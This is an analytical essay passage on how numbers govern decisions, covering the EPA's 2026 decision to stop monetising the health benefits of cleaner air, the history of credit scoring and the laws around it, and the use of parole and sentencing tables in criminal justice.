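The same order required agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) adds that the total cost of new rules, minus the savings from repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". This budget does not count benefits. The $600 million rule in the example would need more than $600 million of savings elsewhere, whether it saved 100 lives or none. Clinton's order remains in effect, but the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*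 finds that the new policies substantially alter how it works. The National Law Review reports that in October 2025 the budget office described OIRA as a "partner in the deregulation agenda".

### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

To value cleaner air, the EPA used to estimate how many tons of pollution a rule would prevent, how much less people would breathe, how many illnesses and deaths this would avert, and the dollar value of averting them. In January 2026, it estimated only the tons in its analysis of new standards for gas turbines. The agency announced there that it was "no longer monetizing benefits" from reducing fine particles and ozone until it was confident enough in its models (EPA, 2026). An internal email extended this language to all proposals from the agency's air office, according to *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (The New York Times,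 2026).

The turbines burn gas to make electricity, increasingly for data centres, and emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form soot and ozone. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring many new turbines to use selective catalytic reduction, which injects ammonia into the exhaust to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Some of the ammonia escapes and can form soot. The final rule required this equipment only for large turbines that run much of the time. The Environmental Defense Fund (2026) compared the proposal with the final rule when it petitioned the EPA to reconsider.

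| | 2024 proposal | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Change in nitrogen oxides in 2032 | −2,659 tons | −296 to −15 tons |
| Extra ammonia in 2032 | 232 tons | 54 tons |
| Health benefits | $107 million to $505 million | no figure |

The EPA cited higher costs as one reason for the change, and wrote that the extra ammonia helped to "tip the scale" against the equipment for smaller turbines. Yet the final rule avoids 178 tons of ammonia in 2032 and allows at least 2,363 more tons of nitrogen oxides. The two pollutants do different amounts of harm per ton, so comparing them requires a common unit. The 2024 analysis used one, and the benefits of reducing nitrogen oxides outweighed the harm from ammonia.

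The agency still calculated that the rule would save turbine owners between $33.8 million and $87 million overall, at a 3 per cent discount rate. This estimate overstates the savings because it includes thirty years of fuel savings from each efficient turbine built by 2032, but the operating costs of the stricter standards only up to 2032.

The EPA mainly argued that its old estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It particularly criticized the shortcut of multiplying tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, which ignores that a ton does more harm upwind of a city than over empty land. It also questioned whether cleaning air that already meets the national standards brings reliable benefits. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which supports the change, adds that most of the rules concerned do not regulate soot or ozone directly.

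Some of this criticism is fair. Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, gives the EPA's central cost estimate for the 2024 soot standard as $590 million in 2032 and the benefits as over $22 billion. That is about $37 in benefits per dollar of cost, but the press release advertised the upper estimate of $77. However, the agency's analyses had always included ranges and tests of their assumptions, and reviewers had repeatedly approved the methods. Resources for the Future, a research institute, points out that the turbine analysis gives a few lines to uncertainty about costs but still estimates them in dollars. Most experts the EPA consulted found no safe threshold for fine particles, so air that meets the standards may still be harmful. The criticism therefore supports wider ranges and better local modelling, which the EPA could have adopted without abandoning the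 estimates.

EPA administrator Lee Zeldin said the agency "will still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits" (ABC News, 2026). Outsiders now cannot check how much weight he gives them. In October 2026 the agency published an analysis of looser standards for oil and gas wells, *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (EPA, 2026). Its summary tables list a dollar gain in economic surplus and an increase in emissions.

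### Where the litigation stands

On 16 March 2026 six environmental and health groups asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the turbine rule. Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026) reports that the oil and gas industry challenged it too. Because the groups cannot sue over a breach of Clinton's order, they rely on the Clean Air Act and on agencies' general duty to give reasons. They argue that the EPA ignored an important part of the problem and dropped its method without letting the public comment.

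Five of the groups also asked the EPA to reconsider. In a notice dated 4 December 2026, the agency refused "in nearly all respects", according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA denies one petition, partially denies another on turbine emission standards* (2026). It rejected the objections about health benefits but agreed to reconsider three narrower points. Opponents have 60 days to challenge the refusal in court. The rule remains in effect, and the March lawsuit appears to still be pending.

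### Who could drop the number

Agencies learned to defend themselves with cost-benefit analysis, as Porter's thesis would suggest, but the White House, the strongest office in the government, had imposed it on them. The requirement constrained the EPA because presidents of both parties wanted it to. Once the White House preferred a different result, nobody else inside the executive branch could insist on the calculation. The EPA's regained discretion belongs to its political leaders, who answer to the president, rather than to the scientists and economists who used to produce the estimates.

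The environmental groups are now demanding a number that many of their allies long distrusted. Ackerman and Heinzerling warned that benefits without a price would be given no weight, and the turbine rule supports their warning. It also supports Sunstein's position, because officials find it easier to give lives little weight when they no longer publish the value of those lives.

When the EPA dropped the number, it had to publish its reasons, which opponents can now attack in court. Other people can still do the calculation because the agency's software for estimating health benefits is public. In November 2026 three researchers used published methods to value the extra air pollution from repealing standards for cars and power plants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the loss at about $780 billion. Officials don't have to respond to that estimate unless a court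 or Congress requires it.

The 2024 soot standard has so far proved harder to remove. It rests on the statutory duty to protect public health that the Supreme Court interpreted in *Whitman*, and the EPA's leaders could not withdraw that duty by changing a method. They asked the appeals court in Washington to throw the standard out, but the judges refused in June 2026 (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*).

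## Credit scoring in the United States and Europe

American lenders began scoring their customers without an order from any president or legislature. A small Californian firm started selling them the idea in the late 1950s, but for more than ten years few of them bought it. Scoring spread widely in the 1970s, while Congress was passing a law against discrimination in credit. The law's sponsors had wanted lenders to look at individuals, not statistics.

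### From character to points

Credit managers used to decide whom to trust by interviewing applicants, telephoning their employers and judging what the trade called character. They also had rules of thumb, which *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012) documents using interviews with the people who built credit scoring and the records of Congress. An executive of the retailer Montgomery Ward told Congress that the trade called these rules "blackballs", because one bad fact was enough to exclude a customer. A Chicago bank told customers who had turned 63 to stop writing cheques on their credit accounts. At Household Finance, a large lender, the application form had a box in which staff circled N for "Negro" or S for "Spanish".

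The economist David Durand tested such beliefs in *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing* (1941). Using about 7,200 loans from 37 lenders, he compared borrowers who had repaid with those who had not. He used discriminant analysis, a new technique that finds the weighted sum of several facts that best separates two groups. People with steady jobs, long residence and bank accounts repaid more often, and women repaid more often than men. But every borrower in the sample had already satisfied a lender, so Durand could not tell how rejected applicants would have behaved, a problem that later scorecards share.

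William Fair and Earl Isaac founded their company, Fair, Isaac, in 1956. They wrote to fifty large lenders offering to calculate the odds that an applicant would repay, and one replied. In 1958 they delivered their first scorecards to that lender, a branch of the American Investment Company in St. Louis. A scorecard is a table that assigns points to each fact about a person, which are added into one score. Clerks did the addition by hand, so the company kept the cards to about ten or twelve questions.

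The table applies six rows of an example card in Poon's history to an imaginary applicant.

| | Applicant's answer | Points | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance company loans | Has one | 0 | 22 |
| Department store accounts | One | 15 | 26 |
| Years at address | Five | 38 | 42 |
| Bank account | Checking only | 28 | 34 |
| Bad marks at the credit bureau | None | 16 | 16 |
| Credit inquiries in six months | Two | −2 | 10 |
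| Total | | 95 | 150 |

Under a blackball rule, a finance company loan would have ended the application, but on a scorecard, five years at the same address can make up for it.

By 1969 seven regional scorecards covered American Investment's 800 offices, and its managers could set one policy for clerks they never met. Better prediction and control over branches are the simpler explanation for the first sales. Porter's thesis does not explain them, because nobody outside the company had demanded the scorecards. Fishelson-Holstine (2004), in *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations*, reports that early systems cut delinquencies by up to 20 to 30 per cent at a similar volume of lending. She was a vice-president of Fair, Isaac, but the direction of her result fits wider evidence that formulas often predict better than experts.

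### Odds and cut-offs

Modern scores usually follow a scale on which a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. Suppose that 600 points means odds of 30 to 1, so that thirty borrowers repay for each one who does not, and that every 20 points double the odds. Then 620 means 60 to 1, and 640 means 120 to 1. In general,

odds = 30 × 2^((score − 600) ÷ 20)

The share of borrowers who default falls from 3.2 per cent (1 in 31) at a score of 600 to 0.8 per cent (1 in 121) at 640.

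A lender that earns $100 on each good loan and loses $3,000 on each bad one breaks even when 30 borrowers repay for every one who defaults, so it sets its cut-off at 600, the score with those odds. At 580, the odds are 15 to 1. Sixteen loans at that score would earn $1,500 and lose $3,000, so the lender refuses all sixteen applicants, although fifteen would have repaid.

Fishelson-Holstine notes that the odds at a given score differ between lenders and change over time, although higher scores should still mean lower risk.

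### A civil rights law that helped the scorers

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Leonor Sullivan, who led the bill in the House of Representatives, wanted lenders to judge applicants on their individual creditworthiness, "not as statistics of loss experience among a class of debtors". The US Commission on Civil Rights went further and advised lenders not to use statistical findings about groups at all.

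Companies that used scorecards replied that their method was the opposite of a blackball. Montgomery Ward, which had 26 scorecards from Fair, Isaac, told Congress that no single fact could get an applicant refused. But a federal official testified that one lender's points system had given a white applicant seven points, an applicant of Spanish origin four and a Black applicant none. The lender, Household, answered that this had been an experimental guide from an outside company and that it had dropped the guide in 1970. Poon identifies the outside company as Fair, Isaac.

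Around that time, a Household executive had said he felt a Black man would not pay as well as an otherwise similar white man. Isaac built two scorecards from Household's records, one with race and one without, and the results were identical. This countered the executive's claim, but the records covered only people Household had accepted. As Poon points out, if its staff had held Black applicants to a stricter standard, those they accepted would have repaid as well as anyone.

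Fair told a Senate committee in 1978 that scorers should be free to use race, sex or religion wherever these improved the prediction. If Congress wanted lenders to accept more women or more Black applicants, he said, it should set a percentage and not restrict the formula. His proposal would at least have made the policy visible. Congress kept the banned characteristics out of the formula and set no percentages.

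The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. They separate credit systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" from all others, known as judgmental systems. To qualify for the first group, according to Skanderson and Ritter's *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards* (2014), a system must be derived from data on recent applicants, for a legitimate business purpose and by accepted statistical methods, and the lender must retest it from time to time. A lender using a qualifying system may give points for age, provided that applicants aged 62 or over do not get fewer of them than younger ones. Lenders using judgmental systems have much less freedom to consider age.

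That privilege was narrow, and scoring helped lenders more when they were accused of discrimination. Under the effects test, which regulators borrowed from employment law, a lender whose practice disproportionately harmed a protected group had to show a business reason for it. The lender could still lose if the accuser identified an equally effective practice that did less harm. A lender with a scorecard already had statistics linking each question to repayment, while a lender that relied on its managers' experience had little evidence. In 1976 the American Bankers Association's magazine told banks that made many consumer loans without scoring that they "had better start doing so – fast, and well".

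By the end of the 1970s, according to Fishelson-Holstine, 60 per cent of the largest banks and 70 per cent of finance companies were scoring at least some of their loans. Bank credit cards were spreading at the same time, so the law does not fully explain the growth. But Robert Sanderson, a senior analyst at Fair, Isaac, told Poon that the Act had forced reluctant lenders to adopt scoring because it let them demonstrate consistency. This part of the history fits Porter's thesis well, since lenders turned to a rule when outsiders demanded a justification, even though those outsiders had asked for attention to the individual.

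### One score for the mortgage trade

Mortgage lenders resisted credit scoring until the 1990s. Many of them sold their loans to Freddie Mac or Fannie Mae, two companies that Congress had chartered to buy mortgages so that lenders would have money to lend again. The two companies issued thick books of guidelines on which loans they would accept. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) describes how badly this worked. Lenders read the same rules differently, so a loan that one of them graded A-minus might be another's B. Brokers, who earned commission only if the loan went through, assembled each applicant's credit report from several sources and could "cleanse" it in the process.

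On 11 July 1995 Freddie Mac announced that it would use the FICO score, which Fair, Isaac had launched in 1989. The score was calculated directly from the files of the credit bureaus, companies that collect records of borrowing and repayment, so brokers could not alter it. Freddie Mac treated 660 as the threshold for a good loan. It reported that borrowers below 620 were 18 times more likely to enter foreclosure than those above 660. Fannie Mae followed within months. Industry insiders thought it had no choice, because it was receiving the loans that Freddie Mac had rejected.

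Freddie Mac meant a FICO score of 660 as a soft threshold that other facts could outweigh. But the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which graded bundles of mortgages for investors, began to press the makers of lending software to include the score. In 1998, half of prime mortgages and 30 per cent of others had a credit score in their data files, and by 2003 nearly all did. Fannie Mae later removed FICO scores from its risk calculation but still required lenders to submit them. Poon infers that the score had become necessary for describing a loan to investors, even when Fannie Mae did not need it to assess the borrower.

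Loan buyers pressed for credit scores, which supports the explanation that numbers let strangers trade. However, these buyers did not act in a free market. Bhide (2017) argues that American rules strongly encouraged lenders to rely on FICO scores, and that such interventions helped the sale of bundled loans grow much larger in the United States than in Europe.

A common score also let lenders charge risky applicants higher interest rates instead of turning most of them away, as they had before. Among subprime loans that lenders sold to investors, the FICO score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 per cent in 2006.

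### The trouble with making an exception

Loan officers resisted mainly by overriding the score, and by the late 1990s this had become risky. In 1999 the Justice Department settled a discrimination case against Deposit Guaranty, a bank whose officers had freely approved people below the cut-off and refused people above it. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003), a debate between supporters and critics of scoring, a lawyer for the American Bankers Association attributes the violations to officers ignoring the scores, not to the scoring model. The bank that took over Deposit Guaranty restricted overrides and reviewed those that staff made.

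In 1996, BankersOnline's *What's The Score On Credit Scoring* warned banks never to make a practice of overriding their scoring systems for the groups they were trying to reach, because "that invalidates the system". It advised banks that wanted flexibility to set up separate programmes in which staff used judgment. In 1997 a federal bank regulator said that if a lender relied on scores alone, two applicants with different scores were not "similarly situated", so treating them differently was not disparate treatment. An officer therefore had a ready defence for following the score but had to explain any departure from it.

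Lenders found it hard to set aside a score even when it was wrong. Peter McCorkell, Fair, Isaac's general counsel, explained in the San Francisco debate that underwriters had once been able to disregard a disputed entry in a credit report if they doubted it. With scoring, the entry continued to affect the score until the bureau corrected its file. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae told lenders they could and should ignore scores based on wrong data, but someone had to document the error, and McCorkell conceded that many lenders did not make the effort. The debate's critic, fair-lending consultant Calvin Bradford, added that a lender might fear having to buy the loan back if an investor later questioned it.

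Regulators had good reason to distrust exceptions, since loan officers could make them for white applicants with marginal scores and refuse them to Black applicants with the same scores. But controls on exceptions discouraged officers from making one even when they knew that a medical bill or a death in the family had led to an applicant's bad record.

### What happened at 620

Economists later used the score's thresholds to study how carefully lenders checked borrowers. A borrower with a score of 621 is almost the same risk as one with 619, so the two should default about equally often.

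*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, 2010) examined subprime mortgages from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold to investors and for which borrowers had supplied little proof of income. There were about twice as many loans to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as just below it, and the loans above 620 defaulted roughly 10 to 25 per cent more often. Keys and his colleagues argued that investors bought loans above 620 more readily, so lenders who expected to sell them had little reason to ask borrowers further questions. Lenders screened applicants below 620 more carefully because they might have to keep those loans.

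Bubb and Kaufman disputed this in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014). In their view, 620 became a threshold because Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae told lenders in the 1990s to take extra care with borrowers who scored below it. Checking a borrower costs money, so a lender may sensibly reserve close checks for people under some fixed score, whether or not it intends to sell the loan. Defaults would then jump at 620 even if investors had no influence. Bubb and Kaufman found such jumps among loans whose chance of being sold did not change at 620, including mortgages too large for the two agencies to buy. Keys and his colleagues defended their explanation with further data in 2012, but the jumps among the large loans are hard to reconcile with it.

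Both sides agree that lenders examined applicants scoring just below 620 more closely than those just above it, and that this closer examination explains the lower defaults below the line. If they are right, human checking still found risks that the score had missed, and lenders were using the score to decide which applicants to check more closely.

### Accuracy and unequal scores

Civil rights groups had kept race out of the formula, but they could not make the results equal. In a deliberately extreme example, Bradford described a lender with 10,000 minority applicants and 90,000 white applicants that refuses everyone who scores below 620. All the minority applicants and 20,000 of the white applicants fall below that line, and one in ten of the people below it would default. Among the applicants who would have repaid, the lender therefore refuses 9,000 from minorities, or 90 per cent of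 all minority applicants, and 18,000 who are white, or 20 per cent of all white applicants.

McCorkell accepted that scoring rejected many good borrowers and a larger share of applicants from some minorities, but he thought the useful comparison was with human judgment. In eight sets of loans his company had studied, scoring could have accepted more applicants on low and moderate incomes without increasing the rate of bad loans. Bradford replied that the data came from lenders who already wanted to replace their old methods, which were probably worse than average. McCorkell had chosen the right comparison, but his evidence that scoring did better was weak. Showing that scoring outperforms loan officers also does not settle the last step of the effects test, which is whether another formula would do as well with less harm.

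Congress had asked for better evidence, and the *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) supplied much of it. Federal Reserve staff took the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people in June 2003 and checked eighteen months later who had fallen seriously behind on a debt. Credit files do not record race, so the Social Security Administration matched the sample to its own records. The staff ranked everyone's score from 1 to 100, with 50 as the population's midpoint.

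| Group | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Asian | 54.8 |
| Non-Hispanic white | 54.0 |
| Hispanic | 38.2 |
| Black | 25.6 |
| Under 30 | 34.3 |
| 62 or over | 68.1 |

Age, sex, marital status, neighbourhood and an estimate of income accounted for more than half of the gap between Black and white people and about three-quarters of the gap between Hispanic and white people. The staff had no data on individuals' wealth, education or employment, so they could not explain the rest.

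Within every group, people with higher scores defaulted less. But Black borrowers fell behind somewhat more often than others with the same score, and Asian borrowers and recent immigrants somewhat less often. Differences in interest rates and loan types explained almost none of this.

The Federal Reserve also tested whether the score stood in for race. Its staff built a model using 19 of the 312 facts in the credit files, then recalculated the weights using people of only one race. A fact that predicted default only because it indicated race would have lost its weight, but the scores hardly changed. When the staff repeated the test for age, they found that the length of a person's credit history partly stood in for age.

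This is good evidence that such scores were not a hidden proxy for race, and that they ranked people usefully in every group. Insurers make the same defence, which they call actuarial fairness, but it does not explain why the groups' records differed. The Federal Reserve could say little about whether scoring had opened credit to people whom loan officers used to refuse, because lenders had adopted scoring too long ago. Surveys from 1983 to 2004 showed more families borrowing, but no clear narrowing of the differences between groups.

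### What a refusal notice tells the borrower

The 1976 law gave refused applicants the right to know the specific reasons. Lenders usually give up to four. When a lender uses a credit score, the reasons are standard phrases known as reason codes, such as "amount owed on accounts is too high".

The applicant with 95 points shows the limits of such reasons. Suppose the cut-off for those six rows is 100. One common method is to choose the reasons that lost the applicant the most points. She lost 22 for the finance company loan, 12 for the inquiries, 11 for having only one store account and 6 for having no savings account, so the notice lists them in that order. It omits the points and the fact that she missed the cut-off by five. Opening a savings account would have raised her score to 101, enough to pass, but the lack of one is listed last.

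The order also depends on whom the lender compares her with. Regulation B's official commentary allows lenders to compare an applicant with the average applicant instead of the best possible one. If most applicants have a finance company loan and so score 0 on that row, the loan may drop off her notice, although nothing about her has changed.

Bradford had seen a worse case, in which a man who had never missed a payment got a low score, mainly for having too many open lines of credit. After he consolidated his debts, the bureaus still gave him low scores because he had too few open lines.

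Reason codes can show borrowers which entry to dispute, such as an unpaid debt they never owed. They can also expose a lender whose stated reasons do not match its treatment of other customers. But they do not reliably tell borrowers what would have changed the decision. For years borrowers could not see their scores. That changed after mortgage brokers began blaming FICO when lenders refused their clients. California gave consumers a right to their scores in 2000, and Fair, Isaac set up a website to sell people their scores.

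### Machine-learned scores and new American rules

Some lenders now use scores from machine-learning models, which can use far more facts than a printed scorecard and let the effect of one fact depend on the others. A recent inquiry might matter a great deal for someone with a short credit history and hardly at all for someone with a long one. The lender therefore can't read the reasons for a decision from a fixed column of lost points. It needs a second calculation to divide the result among the facts, and different methods of doing this can produce different reasons. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had taken over Regulation B, told lenders that using a complicated model did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons.

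More accurate prediction of default may not help all borrowers equally. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther compared machine learning with an older statistical method on American mortgage data in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022). The machine learning models were more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from their use.

The federal government has meanwhile stopped supporting the effects test. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop giving priority to cases that rest on unequal results alone. In November the Bureau proposed to remove the effects test from Regulation B. Under that proposal, a lender would not have to defend a neutral-looking score under the Act merely because it disadvantaged a protected group. The Bureau cannot repeal the duty to give reasons for a refusal by regulation, because that duty is in the statute.

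The mortgage agencies have also reduced their reliance on FICO. In July 2025 their regulator announced that lenders could instead use VantageScore 4.0, from a company that the three national credit bureaus own. That November Fannie Mae dropped its minimum score of 620 for loans that its own software assesses. The software could then weigh the whole application, but neither change returned the decision to a loan officer.

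### Two European rulings

European law addressed the problem through data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. It also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

After a bank refused a German woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the number, so she could not get an explanation from either. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A national court still has to establish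 in each case how heavily the lender relied on the score, and the law allows automated decisions that a contract requires, that national law authorises or to which the customer has explicitly agreed.

In the second case, an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which would not fully explain the result. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to learn, in intelligible form, which personal data the company had used and how. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result could. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

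That kind of explanation would have helped the applicant with 95 points much more than four reason codes, because she could have learned from it that a savings account would have put her above the cutoff. She would not have learned whether the cutoff was set in the right place. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, adds a right to human review of an automated credit assessment.

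SCHUFA has responded with a simpler score, presented in 2025, which uses twelve criteria and gives points that customers can add up themselves. This lets them check the score that the bureau reports to a bank, but only the bank can tell them the minimum score it requires.

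## Risk scores and sentencing tables in criminal justice

Parole boards release prisoners early on conditions and can send back anyone who breaks them, so, like lenders, they have to guess who will keep to an agreement. In 1928, thirteen years before Durand published his study of loans, the sociologist Ernest Burgess offered the Illinois board a way to make that guess by counting.

### Burgess's table

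Burgess took the records of 1,000 men the board had paroled and chose 21 facts about each, including his age, his offence, his earlier convictions and whether he had ever held a job. For each fact, a man scored 1 if men who matched him on it had broken parole less often than average, and 0 otherwise. Burgess added up the scores, giving every fact the same weight, which a lender's scorecard does not do. Schuessler later reprinted his results.

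| Points | Men | Share who broke parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Only one man in the top group violated parole, and his violation was minor. In the bottom group, 19 of the 25 men violated parole, 16 of them with major violations.

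Two prison psychiatrists had also classified each man as likely to break parole, unlikely to break it, or uncertain. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares their forecasts with a rule that predicts success for anyone with at least ten points.

| | First psychiatrist | Second psychiatrist | Ten-point rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when predicting success | 85% | 80% | 86% |
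| Correct when predicting a violation | 30% | 51% | 51% |

The rule did at least as well as the better psychiatrist on each row, and it gave a forecast for every man. But it had an advantage in the comparison, because Burgess had worked out the points from the same men. It was also right about only 722 of the 1,000, seven more than if it had predicted success for all of them. The rule was more useful for ranking, because a board that wanted to release more prisoners could start with men who had 14 points or more. Only four of those 208 broke parole.

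Recht thinks Burgess was arguing for a more liberal and less political parole system. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026) places him in a less flattering history. Some of the early factors required a good deal of judgment. In 1931 Clark Tibbitts published a version that sorted men into social types such as "hobo", "ne'er do well" and "gangster", and an official had to decide which type each man was.

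### Meehl and the specialists

The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed Burgess's comparison and about a dozen others in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). By "clinical" he meant any informal judgment a specialist makes in their head. He asked only whether a specialist or a formula predicts better when both have the same facts and few outcomes are possible. Meehl separated collecting facts from combining them, so a psychiatrist's impression of a prisoner could be one of the formula's inputs.

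Many of his colleagues thought that statistics could not apply to individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport had argued that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because he will either reoffend or not, for reasons in his own life. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill, writing about medicine in 1952, answered the same objection by arguing that if every patient is unique, a doctor cannot learn from earlier patients either.

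Meehl concluded that formulas were seldom worse than specialists and often much better. Later reviews supported this. Recht summarises a 2000 review of 136 predictions by William Grove and colleagues. The formula was more accurate by at least about five percentage points in 46 per cent of them, the two were roughly level in 48 per cent, and the specialist was clearly better in less than 6 per cent. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues compiled 48 predictions. The formula did better in 52 per cent of these, the two were about even in 38 per cent, and the specialist did better in 10 per cent.

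In about half of these comparisons, the specialists did about as well as the formula. These ties still count against the specialists, because the formula is much cheaper to run.

### Why a formula wins on average

Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average. Burgess's 85 men with five or six points show how the argument works. Of these, 57 broke parole, or 67 per cent. Suppose each forecaster must state a probability, *p*, that a man will break parole. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between *p* and what happened, which counts as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If the points are all anybody knows, these 85 men look identical and must all get the same forecast. The average penalty is then

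0.67 × (1 − p)² + 0.33 × p²

A forecast of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.27, and 0.5 gives 0.25. Forecasting the group's rate, 0.67, gives the lowest possible penalty, 0.22.

The general version sorts everybody into groups whose members have the same recorded facts. If group *x* contains *n* of the *N* people and a share *q* of them have the outcome, then for any penalty *S*,

average penalty = sum over groups of (n ÷ N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

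Each bracket contains only one group's forecast, so a forecaster can minimise the brackets one at a time. The best forecast for a group therefore depends only on the penalty and *q*. With the Brier score, the slope of each bracket is 2(p − q), which is zero when *p* equals *q*. If forecasts are scored only as right or wrong, the best forecast is whichever outcome is more common in the group. For Burgess's men, that means predicting a violation only for those with fewer than seven points, which would have been correct for 757 of them.

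Meehl had considered the specialist's best reply, which is that people notice things the table leaves out. His example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the 90 per cent. Meehl accepted this, but wanted to count how often people were right about such exceptions, and so held that "always the actuary will have the final word". Suppose a parole officer picks out 20 of the 85 men and says they are different and will behave. About a third of the 85 behaved, so 20 men chosen at random should include six or seven successes. If 15 of hers succeed, she is probably noticing something the table misses, but if only six do, the board should stop listening to her.

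People do sometimes notice important facts that an algorithm misses. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, reports suggestive evidence that workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, regardless of the risk the algorithm had predicted.

### What the proof leaves out

The algebra is sound, but it shows only that no one can beat the best possible use of a given form by using the same form differently. A real judge also sees the defendant, and a real table is never the best possible one, because its makers can't know the rates in advance and have to use past rates instead. Recht warns that records are often incomplete, that populations change, and that some medical risk assessments stay in use for decades although they become ineffective within years. The case for replacing an actual judge with an actual table therefore rests on studies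 like those that Grove and Ægisdóttir collected, not on the algebra.

Someone also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. If a parole board thinks that wrongly releasing a man is as bad as wrongly keeping him, it should hold the groups in which more than half would break parole, or 110 of Burgess's men. If it thinks a wrongful release is three times as bad, it should hold every group with a rate above 25 per cent, or 485 men. Both boards use the same table, and no amount of data on parole violations could show which is right. Meehl's argument applies only after someone has settled that question, which is most of what people disagree about in criminal justice.

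### The federal parole score

For decades hardly any parole boards outside Illinois used such tables. The federal board adopted one in the early 1970s, when prisoners, courts and members of Congress were attacking the board for deciding cases arbitrarily and without giving reasons. It worked with researchers to develop a grid with the seriousness of the offence on one axis and a "salient factor score" on the other. The score originally ran from 0 to 11 and covered earlier convictions, heroin use, schooling, employment and a few other facts. Each cell gave a range of months to serve.

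In 1976 Congress wrote the guidelines into law and renamed the board the US Parole Commission. Officials could still depart from a range for good cause, but they had to give the prisoner specific written reasons. The episode fits Porter's thesis closely, but the guidelines did not save the agency. In 1984 Congress abolished parole for future federal offenders and turned its attention to how judges set sentences.

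### A table for judges

Before the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, a federal judge could impose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum without explaining it, and appeals courts rarely interfered. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, attacked this in 1973 as "law without order." Liberals in Congress disliked the unequal treatment of similar defendants and conservatives disliked lenient judges, so the two sides joined to pass the Act, which set up the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The commission's guidelines took effect on 1 November 1987.

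The guidelines are a table of 258 cells, with 43 offence levels down the side and six categories of criminal history across the top. A man who robs a bank while showing a gun starts at level 20 for robbery. The bank adds 2 levels, the gun adds 5, and a prompt guilty plea takes off 3, so he ends at level 24. If his short record puts him in category II, his range is 57 to 71 months. PolicyRisk uses the same cell as its example. The top of a range can generally exceed the bottom by no more than a quarter or six months, whichever is greater.

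The sentencing table mainly sets punishments rather than predicting behavior. The Commission started from the sentences judges had given in about 10,000 past cases, then raised some of them. But a criminal record raises the sentencing range partly because people with long records reoffend more often, so the table also contains a kind of risk score.

A judge could leave the range only for a circumstance that the Commission had not adequately considered, and had to state what it was. The losing side could then appeal. A correctly calculated sentence inside the range was practically safe from appeal, so authority had passed to the table. Some of the judges' discretion went to prosecutors. In the bank robbery, the prosecutor could charge the gun as a separate crime with its own minimum sentence. Only the prosecutor could request a reduced sentence for a defendant who had helped to catch somebody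 else.

Federal judges have their jobs for life, and they openly resisted the federal sentencing guidelines. Within about a year, some 200 of them had ruled the guidelines unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld the guidelines in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989). Judge Lawrence Irving of San Diego resigned in protest. In *Koon v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court told appeal courts to respect trial judges' reasons for departing from the guidelines, but Congress made departures easier to overturn in the PROTECT Act of 2003.

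### What Booker changed

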